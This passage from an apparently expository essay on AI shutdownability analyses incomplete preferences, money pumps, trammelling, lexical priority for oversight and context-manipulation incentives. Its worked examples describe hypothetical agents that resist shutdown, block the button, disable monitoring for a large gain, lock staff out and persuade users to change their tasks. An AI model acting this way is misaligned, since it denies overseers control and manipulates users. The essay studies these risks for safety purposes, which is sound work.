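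This reply reduces the loss of usefulness but does not eliminate it. An agent writing a report might need another hour, and its user might be happy to grant one. If the only benefit of asking were a better chance of running longer, a neutral agent would make no effort to ask. In the paperclip example, an owner who wanted clips and had no worries about safety would lose 31 clips on average.

Thorstad also compares the POST-agent to a tax dodger. The dodger reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that in either case they would rather have kept the money, so they don't pay. The dodger overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST-agent seems to make the same mistake when it compares options one length at a time.

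Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. The owner would rather lose $10 than have the windscreen smashed, so the owner should pay to make that less likely. The POST-agent, by contrast, does not prefer a long life with 95 clips to a short one with 10, so it overlooks nothing it cares about when it ignores the odds.

That answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent's user may care a lot about the odds, as the choice between working and stealing shows. Thornley accepts this and argues that the damage is limited, because people can shut the agent down after the theft and retrain it to dislike stealing. This argument is reasonable for small thefts that someone notices, but it is weaker if the first reckless act does lasting harm or if nobody connects it with the agent.

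The lost performance also gives developers a reason to fill the preference gap. A company that measured only the coins collected would see the DReST agent leave the more valuable coin behind in about half its runs, and could correct this by training it to prefer running longer. The retrained agent would collect more coins and have more complete preferences, but it would always press the button that delays its shutdown.

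## Whether filling the gaps is an improvement by the agent's own standards

A company that trains its agent to prefer running longer fills a gap in the agent's preferences for the company's reasons. An agent might also fill its own gaps, if doing so would better satisfy the preferences it already has. The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that it would. Wentworth had published the opposite view four years earlier. He described an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, and saw nothing wrong with it because nobody could exploit it. Nate Soares later persuaded him that such an agent still misses out on gains.

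### A contract about pizza

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David have to share a pizza. Their utilities for the toppings are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They start with cheese and receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping. They accept an offer if both prefer the new topping, and otherwise one of them vetoes it. We can treat the pair as a single agent made of two subagents, or parts with their own utility functions. This agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, so it has a preferential gap.

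John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. Together, those swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto over one of the swaps. If both vetoes go, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

A simple exchange of vetoes might be a bad deal for one of them. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would lose his favourite of the three more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw. When the two men sign, the draw decides whether each gives up his veto, with the probabilities set so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy doesn't change.

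Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any topping except cheese, which makes 64 equally likely sequences of three offers. Let John always give up his veto and David give up his with probability 2/3. The average number of sequences that end with each topping is then:

| Final topping | Both vetoes kept | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 9 |
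| Sausage | 37 | 37 |

The contract shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each man's expected utility rises by 3/64.

### The claim that only maximisers are stable

Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this example by calling preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of the others. This is the same pattern as a preferential gap, with B as the improved version of A. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

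An agent with such a trio can adopt a preference for C over A with one probability, and a preference for B over C with another. The first change makes C more common and the second makes it less common. Because both effects vary smoothly with the probabilities, some combination of the two leaves the frequency of C unchanged. The agent then gets B more often and A less often, which is an improvement because it already preferred B to A.

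Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents without such a trio are already utility maximisers. We can put two options in the same group whenever the agent has no preference between them. If the agent prefers one option in a group to one option in another, it must prefer every option in the first group to every option in the second, because otherwise there would be such a trio. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps always has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that only utility maximisers have no such incentive.

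This would be a problem for the proposal to keep agents shutdownable by giving them gaps. In a later post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth considers an agent that prefers a good run to a poor run but has no preference between being shut down and either kind of run. It could commit to sometimes causing its own shutdown when a run is going to be poor, and to sometimes preventing a shutdown to have a good run. With the right probabilities, it would be shut down as often as before. A reader asked why this matters if the frequency is the same. Another commenter answered that the overseers want to choose when the button gets pressed, and this agent would sometimes press it when they wanted it left alone and sometimes block it when they needed it.

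Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as an intuitive sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This combination makes most sense if something far-sighted, such as a designer or a training process, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. The argument also assumes that both men expect the same offers. If they disagreed, there might be no probabilities that both found attractive, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement instead.

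### The Caprice Rule

Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. John and David follow what he calls a myopic veto rule: they refuse any trade unless they prefer the new pizza to the one they have, whatever might come next. That rule protects the owner of the Fabergé egg, who would keep the egg and the dollar. It fails when the last option in the sequence is better than the first, because the agent refuses the intermediate step.

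Thornley instead proposes the Caprice Rule, based on one that the philosopher Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. In effect, the agent never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down or one it knows it can still reach. Otherwise, it can choose freely.

The rule prevents both kinds of pump. If the egg's owner swaps the egg and the dollar for the wedding album, they can't then swap the album for the egg alone, because they have already turned down something better. If John and David have mushroom and know that anchovy and then pepperoni are on offer, they have to accept the anchovy, because keeping the mushroom would leave them with something worse than they could have had. They can then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni. They never end up with mushroom, so a contract wouldn't improve the outcome.

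Following the rule doesn't make the pair's preferences complete. If they were offered a simple choice between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni, they might still pick either. As with the ice cream customer, no utility function fits these choices.

The Caprice Rule does require foresight, since the pair has to know that the pepperoni is coming. But Thornley argues that an agent without foresight is under no pressure to change its preferences, because it doesn't know it could have had pepperoni and so won't notice that it has missed out. He compares it to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to them, would have won.

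Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might gain by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences. But the original worry was that capable agents would complete their own preferences, whatever their designers wanted. A designer who wants an agent to stay shutdownable can leave the gaps in. Thornley allows that the training process might make this difficult, but that would be a practical problem rather than a consequence of the money pumps.

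He also doubts that completing the preferences always helps the designer. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B, with no preference between them. In one pump, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, an improved version of A. In the other, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. Both pumps are equally likely, and the agent can't tell which it is in. If it chooses A with probability p, the chance that it passes up an improvement on what it gets is

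0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

The designer can't change this figure by committing the agent to A or to B. If the chances of the two pumps were instead 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing B would reduce the figure to 0.4. But the agent would then never end up with A or B+, and its preferences don't determine whether that is a good exchange.

The example weakens Wentworth and Lorell's argument less than it seems to, because it concerns only the agent's first choice. Suppose the agent tosses a coin between A and B and then, under the veto rule, declines whatever it is offered next, so it ends up with each half the time. If the designer makes it accept the improved option whenever one comes up, it ends up with A, B, A+ and B+ a quarter of the time each. The chance of a dominated result is still 0.5, but the agent's prospects seem better by its original preferences. The designer changed them by filling gaps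 in those preferences, adding a preference for A+ over B and one for B+ over A.

### Trades that may never come

Wentworth replied that the main difficulty is knowing which trades will be available, rather than short-sightedness. The Caprice Rule requires this knowledge, and real agents seldom have it. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni afterwards. Wentworth suspected that the rule works by exploiting small, tidy decision trees that are little like real environments.

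Thornley showed that the rule extends to uncertain trades. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer later, and the pair predicts that it would accept with probability p. Taking the anchovy now then gives a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and otherwise anchovy. The pair compares this lottery with mushroom and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice leads to a lottery that it ranks below another it could have had. An agent can handle a longer series of uncertain trades in the same way, by predicting its later choices and working backwards.

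One reader still thought that keeping the mushroom would be a waste. If the pepperoni offer comes and the pair would have taken it, they have missed something better than mushroom. If it doesn't come, they have mushroom instead of anchovy, and they don't regard mushroom as any better. This suggests the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if it turns out better in some circumstances and worse in none, where an outcome doesn't count as worse if there is a gap between it and the alternative.

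Thornley showed that this principle, though it sounds sensible, leads to a preference cycle. For example, someone might have no preference between a career as an accountant (A) and one as a musician (B), even if either pays a dollar more (A+, B+) or a dollar less (A−, B−).

- B beats a coin toss between B− and A+, because B is better than B− and unranked against A+.
- That toss beats A, because A+ is better than A, and B− is unranked against A.
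- A beats a toss between A− and B+, by the same reasoning.
- That toss beats B.

The person would prefer B to the first toss, the first toss to A, A to the second toss, and the second toss to B. These preferences form a cycle, so a principle meant to stop an agent from wasting a dollar would expose the agent to the most effective money pump. This is a good reason to reject the principle, but it doesn't show that the pair is right to keep the mushroom.

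### An improvement that appears only in the odds

The pizza contract relies on a weaker principle. Given the same three offers, the contract turns some mushroom pizzas into anchovy, some anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, and occasionally a pepperoni pizza into anchovy. In every case, John and David have no preference between the pizza they get and the one they would have had without the contract. The contract never turns a mushroom pizza into a pepperoni one, because with their vetoes in place they end up with mushroom only if nobody offers them pepperoni or sausage after they get it, and the contract can't change which offers they receive. The improvement appears only when one compares the overall chances of getting each pizza.

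Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine whether an agent has to care about an improvement of this kind. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances, but of outcomes the agent prefers, which favours the contract. Under a rival principle, Statewise Maximality, an agent may refuse to rank one gamble below another if the first is guaranteed not to give an outcome the agent likes less than the other's, so John and David may keep their vetoes. Francis and Gustafsson argue for Stochastic Dominance, which doesn't lead to the accountant's cycle because it doesn't apply to any of the four comparisons.

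If that argument is right, John and David were making a mistake by the standard of their own preferences. But the mistake lies in how they traded, and they could correct it without changing what they prefer, by agreeing on a plan that leads to the same trades as the contract.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

Resolute choice means making a plan and keeping to it, even if the agent might choose differently when deciding afresh later. The philosopher Edward McClennen set out the idea in 1990 as a kind of cooperation between an agent's present self and its future selves. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects it as irrational, because a resolute agent's choice can depend on options that are no longer available. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises the more practical question of whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible, since people often abandon their plans when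 the time comes to act.

Thornley thinks neither objection matters much for an artificial agent. A designer only needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and an agent clearly can. If training can produce such an agent, money pumps give it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

Resolute choice also requires less sacrifice from an agent with gaps than from an agent with cycles. The professor in the corrupt dean's office could avoid paying $20 by planning to end up with a particular contract, but any such plan would require refusing something they preferred. To keep A, they would have to turn down C at the end. To get C, they would have to turn down B on the way, and to get B, they would have to refuse the chance to keep A for $20. The owner of the egg never has to refuse something they prefer. Once they have the wedding album, their plan is to keep it rather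 than take the egg alone, and they have no preference between the two.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formally develops a rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). He calls an agent invulnerable if no money pump can lead it to a sure loss, whether its preferences require the choices that lead there or only permit them. Under DSM, the agent at each choice discards any available plan that it ranks below another, along with any that it considers exactly equal to a discarded one. It then picks any remaining plan that it wouldn't have ranked below another remaining plan at an earlier stage, when more options may have been open.

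In the egg example, DSM works like the Caprice Rule. After the first trade, the owner can keep the album or take the egg alone. Both are acceptable at that point, but the egg alone is worse than the egg with a dollar, which was an option earlier, so the owner keeps the album. An agent following the rule never has to choose against its own preferences.

Petersen's results require only that no cycle contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. If an agent meets this condition, knows what choices it will face, looks ahead and follows DSM, it never ends up with something it ranks below another result it could have reached. This also holds under uncertainty, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice doesn't need that proviso. It does need the extra step in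 DSM, because the simpler rule of discarding worse plans isn't enough to guarantee the result.

The proofs cover any number of choices and any kind of uncertainty, so they resolve part of Wentworth's complaint about small decision trees. An agent with mistaken beliefs about its future can still miss out on something better, but so can an expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs, and completing the agent's preferences wouldn't correct them. Invulnerability is therefore a poor reason to fill the gaps, at least for an agent that can plan.

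### Trammelling

A planning agent may avoid losses only by behaving as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. Petersen named this trammelling. For example, the egg's owner keeps the album whenever they reach the second trade, as someone who preferred the album to the egg would. If planning produces the same behavior as complete preferences, leaving the gaps in may achieve nothing.

Petersen argues that trammelling isn't a real problem for agents that know which choices they will or might face. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, placed in opposite directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that the mule preferred the hay, because it could have gone either way and might go for the water if it faced the same choice tomorrow.

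Treating an agent's preferences as complete would also give wrong predictions about other choices. Suppose an agent never takes A when A+ is available but has no preference between A+ and B. Describing it as indifferent between A+ and B works for a choice among A, A+ and B. But if the agent is next offered A+, B and an improved B+, that description implies that it will certainly take B+, when it may well take A+.

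Wentworth objected that this is the wrong test for shutdown, because the overseers care about what the agent does after it has chosen a plan, and it doesn't help them that the agent could have chosen another. An agent that settled at the start on a plan in which it keeps running might then prevent anyone from pressing the button, just as it would if it had preferred to keep running. On this view, all the trammelling still happens under DSM, but at the first moment.

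Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent shutdownable. In his view, the gaps matter because they leave the agent with no reason to shift probability from one length of life to another, and Thornley's further conditions are needed for the rest. This seems right, but it means that without those conditions, Petersen's theorems show that gaps are compatible with competent planning, not that a planning agent won't interfere with the shutdown button.

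A stronger form of trammelling can occur when an agent faces choices it had never considered. Suppose the egg's owner turns down the egg with a dollar in favour of the album, expecting no further choices. A stranger then offers to trade the egg alone for the album. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by having the agent avoid anything worse than an option it knowingly passed up. The egg alone is worse than the egg with a dollar, so the owner must keep the album, and the earlier choice has in effect filled the gap between album and egg. This couldn't have happened if the surprise had only rearranged the options the owner already knew about.

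Petersen also proves a limit on this effect. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, then the agent remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes, however many surprises there are. In the shutdown proposal, each length of life would form a class, provided that the agent can rank all lives of the same length. The agent would then always be free to choose the best life of any given length.

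The proof leaves out chance events, and it requires that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The ice cream customer fails this second condition. They can compare mint with raisins to both pistachio and plain mint, but they can't compare pistachio to plain mint. The theorem therefore applies better to the complete gaps between lives of different lengths than to everyday gaps.

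Thornley is more willing than Petersen to concede that trammelling happens. In a comment on Wentworth's later post, he accepts that resolute agents with incomplete preferences act in money pumps as if their preferences were complete. He thinks this is harmless because trammelling only fills gaps in the agent's preferences and never overturns existing ones. His agent already prefers to allow shutdown rather than give something up to resist it. To be trammelled into resisting, it would also have to face a choice between a life certain to be short and one certain to be long, and later a choice in which both lengths were possible. A competent agent wouldn't treat a length of life as impossible and later treat it as possible.

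### Whether an agent would keep a gap

These replies show that an agent with gaps need not fill them, but not that it would object if someone else filled them or that it would take care to preserve them.

Agents often have a reason to protect their preferences. If an agent prefers X to Y, it will usually resist a change that would make it prefer Y to X, because it would then choose Y, against its present preference. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals.) But if the agent has a gap between X and Y, it loses nothing when someone makes it prefer X, because it never ranked X below Y.

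Thornley pointed this out himself and called it a serious limitation. Wentworth had similarly noticed that in Thornley's counterexamples to the contract argument, the agent was always indifferent between its original preferences and the completed ones. If an agent's preferences don't determine whether its gaps survive, the gaps could disappear as a side effect of some other change, such as a rewrite that speeds up its decisions. As a remedy, Thornley considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he said he wouldn't want to rely on this.

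The philosopher Tim L. Williamson offers a more hopeful answer. He argues that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, because filling a gap also changes how an agent chooses between other options, and some of those choices will look bad by its current preferences. When Thornley discussed the argument, he had read only a short version and wasn't convinced by it.

The paperclip agent shows how such an argument could succeed. If it came to rank all lives by the number of clips, it would give up 5 clips to make a long life more likely. That trade would leave it worse off at each length of life, by its present preferences. So an agent that follows Neutrality has a reason to refuse the change if it expects to face this choice. Filling the gap would lead the agent to reverse a preference it already has, not just break a tie.

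The same argument fails for John and David. If they replaced their vetoes with a single ranking based on the sum of their utilities, it would never place an option above one they both preferred. The ranking would fill their gaps with new preferences but keep every preference they already shared, even about gambles. So whether an agent has Williamson's kind of reason to keep its gaps depends on how it handles chance.

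*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) helps explain the difference. It proves that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance, one of the conditions Thornley uses to extend POST to lotteries. For example, suppose an agent has no preference about whether to trade one orange for three apples, or about whether to trade one apple for three oranges. A coin toss between the two trades gives, on average, an extra apple and an extra orange. If the agent judges lotteries by their averages, it will want the toss, but Negative Dominance forbids this because the agent wants neither trade.

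John and David satisfy independence and judge gambles by their averages, so an expected-utility maximiser can have all the preferences they share. Thornley's agent satisfies Negative Dominance and violates independence. Every expected-utility maximiser satisfies independence, so any way of filling the agent's gaps must change some of its present preferences about lotteries. Violating independence has drawbacks, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep its gaps.

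The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent expects to lose. Suppose someone offers the paperclip agent 6 extra clips, however long it lives, for letting them fill the gap. It would then end up with 11 clips in a short life and 101 in a long one, compared with 10 and 100 if it refused. A neutral agent would accept the offer and, once the gap was filled, would start giving up clips to avoid shutdown.

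## Turning absolute limits into finite prices and local goals into global ones

An agent that follows Neutrality would let someone fill its preferential gaps in return for 6 paperclips. A designer might want a firmer safeguard, such as a rule that the agent never escapes oversight, however many paperclips it could gain. Such a rule gives staying under oversight absolute priority over gaining paperclips, which conflicts with continuity.

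Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and staff watch the agent through a monitoring system. The company gives monitoring absolute priority, so no amount of maintenance work is worth a monitoring outage. The agent prefers a successful upgrade to doing nothing, and doing nothing to an outage. Continuity requires it to prefer attempting the upgrade to doing nothing if the risk of an outage is small enough, but the company's rule requires it to do nothing if there is any risk at all.

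The axiom has some appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a version for permissible choices, in which a wrong choice stays wrong if the probabilities change very slightly. The company's rule doesn't meet this condition, because doing nothing is wrong if the upgrade is perfectly safe but is the only right choice if the upgrade carries a one-in-a-trillion risk.

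### What a finite penalty permits

An engineer can make the agent satisfy continuity by replacing the rule with a penalty. Suppose an upgrade is worth 11 points and carries a 1% risk of an outage, and the penalty for an outage is 1,000 points. The upgrade's expected score is

11 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.

Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent goes ahead with an upgrade it would previously have refused. For a large enough gain, it would even turn the monitoring off on purpose.

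| Treatment of an outage | Risk the agent will take for a gain of 11 | Gain that justifies a deliberate outage |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | Anything below 1.1% | Anything above 1,000 |
| Penalty of 1,000,000 | Anything below 0.0011% | Anything above 1,000,000 |
| Absolute priority | None | None |

A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious but doesn't restore the rule. Both penalties satisfy continuity, so the engineer can't use the axiom to choose between them. Testing may not reveal that the rule is gone. If every test offers a gain of less than 10 for a 1% risk, the agent with the smaller penalty will refuse every time, as it did before the repair.

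The repaired agent's restraint also depends on its estimates of what it stands to gain. If it values an upgrade at 11 points when the true figure is 5, it will wrongly take the 1% risk. Under the absolute rule, this mistake would have made no difference.

Developers can introduce such trade-offs without meaning to. Nayebi (2025) points out in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that common training methods merge all of a system's norms into a single learned reward. Nothing then guarantees that obeying the off-switch will outweigh doing well at the task when the two conflict.

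### Utilities in order of priority

We can represent the company's rule by giving each option two numbers, first the negative of the chance of an outage and then the expected gain from maintenance. Doing nothing gets (0, 0) and the risky upgrade gets (−0.01, 11). The agent picks the option with the higher first number and uses the second only to break ties, so it does nothing.

These utilities are lexicographic. They are also non-Archimedean, because no number of upgrades adds up to one outage. Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that ordered utilities can represent any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apart from continuity.

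An infinite penalty makes an agent unable to tell large risks from small ones. Smith describes a doctor with three drugs that would each save a dying patient but might cause a fatal reaction, with risks of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. With ordered utilities, the drugs' first numbers are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor chooses the third drug.

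### A proof about shutdown instructions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* applies ordered utilities to shutdown. In its model, each of a robot's options specifies whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. A human has told the robot either to shut down or to stay on, and it must obey. Its ranking of task results must also not depend on whether it shuts down, and its ranking of shutting down against staying on must not depend on the task result.

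If there are finitely many task options and the robot's preferences are otherwise orderly, the last requirement means that its utility is a shutdown score plus a task score. The first result is that the shutdown score must depend on the instruction. Suppose task scores can differ by up to 100. For the robot to always obey an order to shut down, shutting down must score over 100 more than staying on. For it to always obey an order to stay on, staying on must score over 100 more than shutting down. Fixed shutdown scores can't meet both conditions, but a bonus of 101 for following whichever instruction the robot receives ensures that it obeys.

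That bonus is finite, so it doesn't violate continuity. But with 11 tasks, the total task scores could differ by 1,100, and a bonus of 101 would no longer be enough. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no obvious limit. An infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to compare one obedient option with another. The paper's solution is to rank options first by whether they follow the instruction and then by their total task score, which works for any number of tasks.

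The word "requires" in the title is therefore a little strong for this part of the argument. A designer who can limit the total gain from all tasks can use a finite bonus. The model also assumes that the robot determines for certain whether it shuts down, so the first number never involves risk. The human can make mistakes about the task but not about the shutdown instruction. The paper leaves open how to implement ordered utilities and how to handle a robot that accepts a loss now to influence the shutdown button later. It recommends building in the shutdown priority by hand and learning only the task scores from people's choices. If the training data omitted the instructions, the robot would learn to prefer shutting down or staying on, whichever people had chosen more often.

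Nayebi obtains a similar priority from finite weights. In the simplest version of the model, an agent can act immediately, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself off. Its utility has five parts. The part with the most weight is +1 for waiting and −1 for the other two actions, and the part with the least weight is the value of the task, which has fixed upper and lower limits. Suppose we keep only these two parts and the task value lies between −10 and 10. A weight of 11 on waiting is then enough to make the agent always wait, because by waiting it gains 22 points on the first part and loses at most 20 on the second.

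An agent can therefore satisfy continuity and still never cross a line, if its possible gains are bounded and the line concerns its own action. The server agent faces a different problem, because it can't determine for certain whether an outage will happen. Nayebi's guarantee also weakens if the agent has to learn the five parts from data, becoming an upper bound on the chance of failure that depends on the errors in the agent's learned utilities and planning.

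### When almost everything carries some risk

The most serious objection to absolute priorities is that they can forbid almost everything. Every server upgrade has a tiny chance of causing an outage, and so does doing nothing, because neglected machines break down. The agent considers the second number only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. In practice, it would put all its effort into preventing outages and ignore any maintenance that didn't protect the monitoring. It might even lock staff out of the monitoring system in case one of them broke it by accident.

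*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes a similar problem in ethics. Some philosophers hold that producing a great work of art is worth more than any number of small improvements to people's lives. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if someone pays for their training. A donor who agreed with these philosophers and took every such chance seriously would give all their money to artists and none to the poor.

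The company could apply its rule only when an outage is certain. The agent could then do its job, but the rule would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

A more natural reply is to ignore risks below some threshold. If the agent may ignore any risk of less than 1%, it can perform an upgrade with a 0.9% risk of an outage. But if it performs a hundred such upgrades, with independent risks, the chance of at least one outage is about 60%. If the threshold applies to the total risk instead, the agent must stop after one upgrade, because two carry a combined risk of almost 1.8%. Huemer points out that a rule of this kind would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country, because millions of trials would almost certainly convict someone innocent, however careful each court was. A designer would also have to decide whether different copies of an agent share one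 allowance of risk. If they do, one copy may have to stop work because of risks another has already taken.

The threshold's treatment of gains is also a problem. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that if some benefit outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk. A threshold blocks this inference at one particular probability, and the choice of that probability is hard to justify.

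Smith shows that what a threshold excludes can also depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in 5 million. They want to cure a friend's headache with a random pill from a pile of 10 million, all painkillers except for ten that are poisonous. The chance of poisoning the friend is one in a million, so they take it into account. But if they count each poisonous pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only one in 10 million, and they ignore all ten. If they count each painkiller separately too, they ignore every outcome and have nothing left to compare.

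In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) defends absolute priorities against the objection from risk. One proposal in the paper is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than the action's most likely outcome. This always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith shows that the verdict can still change with the description.

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that would be very abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation. A person can drive to the pharmacy despite the risk of a fatal crash, because a fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need such an explanation. The person can't ignore the risk of drawing a poisonous pill from a pile known to contain some, because that would need no special explanation, however finely we divide the outcomes. This solves the problem of description but ties decisions less closely to probability.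 Someone following the rule could accept the drive and refuse the pill even if the drive were more likely to kill someone.

### Limits on actions

An absolute limit is easier to follow if it applies to what an agent does rather than to what happens. The server agent could have a rule that it must not itself switch off the monitoring. It would then have no reason to lock out the staff and could carry out upgrades without breaking the rule. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* similarly argues that an absolute ban on killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, because any drive could kill someone. An instruction to shut down is much clearer than such a ban, and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot.

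Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a few rules of this kind, called "hard constraints". The company says that such rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that a model may follow them too rigidly or apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw.

A limit on actions does not guarantee anything about the result. The server agent would never switch off the monitoring, but the rule would not stop it from carrying out an upgrade with a 50% chance of causing an outage. Nayebi proves that an agent can defer to humans in the required way and still do more harm than good on average.

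An agent can also be uncertain whether a rule covers a particular action. Huemer considers a rule against intentionally harming innocent people and asks how it applies to someone who is only probably guilty. The server agent has the same problem if it wants to stop an unlabelled program that has a 5% chance of being the monitoring system. It must again refuse if there is any risk, ignore risks below a threshold, or weigh the risk against the gain.

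Huemer favours finite weights, which scale with the probability of harm. If an outage counts for 1,000 points, a 1% chance of one counts for 10. For most risks, this seems better than an absolute rule. But the company can combine the two approaches. It can absolutely ban a few actions that the agent can easily recognise, such as switching off the monitoring, and set a large penalty for risking an outage in other ways. The agent would still accept the upgrade that gains 11 points at a 1% risk of an outage, but it would not deliberately switch off the monitoring for any gain.

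### Preferences within a task and between tasks

A finite penalty puts maintenance and oversight on a single scale. An agent with complete preferences across all its work must also be able to compare results from unrelated tasks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is often better not to require complete preferences.

Tan and colleagues distinguish global coherence, which covers everything an agent might do, from local coherence, which holds only within a task. They think of tools as locally coherent. A chess program can rank every move in a game without any preference about whether its owner plays chess or goes for a walk. They also argue that people are often willing to weigh their values against each other within a narrow task, such as buying groceries, but not across their whole lives. An AI system with a complete ranking of careers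 might steer its users toward the one it ranked highest, even if they had not yet formed a preference.

Many systems have only local goals because they do a limited amount of computation and then stop, and have no representation of themselves or the world around them. These limits don't apply to a general-purpose assistant that works on many tasks and understands that its user chooses them. Even if a developer scores each task by its own standards to keep the assistant's goals local, an assistant that maximises the sum of its scores can gain by influencing which tasks it receives.

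Suppose an assistant prepares tax returns and proofreads letters. It can score at most 5 on a return, because the user's receipts are a mess, and 9 on a batch of letters. Today it has a return to prepare. If it does its best, it scores 5, and there is a 20% chance that tomorrow's job will be letters rather than another return. It could instead spend some of its effort on persuading the user to send the returns elsewhere. Today's score would fall to 4, but the chance of letters tomorrow would rise to 90%. Its expected totals are

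5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 10.8 if it does its best, and

4 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.6 if it persuades the user.

The assistant therefore does worse work now to change what the user asks for later. Tan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. They note that the shutdown problem is a special case, because shutdown moves an agent into a situation where it can earn no more reward.

Their alternative resembles POST, but with sequences of tasks instead of lengths of life. The assistant has complete preferences between outcomes with the same tasks at the same times, and no preference between outcomes whose tasks or times differ. If tomorrow's job is another return, doing its best gives a total of 10 and persuading the user gives 9. If the job is letters, the totals are 14 and 13. Doing its best is better in both cases, so the assistant has no reason to persuade the user, as long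 as it ignores the odds of each sequence the way a neutral agent ignores the odds of each length of life.

This makes the assistant somewhat less useful. Suppose the user leaves it for an hour with a tax return due tonight and some letters that can wait. It has no preference about which to work on, so it may proofread the letters while the user misses the deadline. It also has no reason to suggest that the user switch to a more important job.

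The user can solve the immediate problem by combining both jobs into one task and saying which comes first. But if the task is as broad as "handle my paperwork this year", the assistant can again raise its total by steering the user away from tax returns.

Tan and colleagues don't claim that gaps between tasks are always necessary. Developers could instead keep powerful systems limited in scope, or try to balance the rewards for different tasks so that an assistant gains nothing by switching. Tan and colleagues also say it is still unclear how to build in such gaps at scale, and that the training method Thornley and his co-authors developed for lengths of life may not carry over to changes of task.

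## Becoming an expected-utility maximiser with mistaken values

An agent that can weigh an outage against an upgrade, and a tax return against a batch of letters, can have a single utility function for everything it does. The axioms don't ensure that this function is correct. If the function is mistaken, the agent may have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

### From avoiding waste to guarding a goal

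*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to turn their goals into explicit utility functions, unless their designers take steps to prevent it. A talk from the same year (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009) summarises the argument. Economic competition and natural selection tend to remove preference cycles and similar weaknesses, but only those that a rival is already exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for every weakness that anyone might exploit. Omohundro expects it to remove them all, if doing so does not take too many resources, and so to become an expected-utility maximiser.

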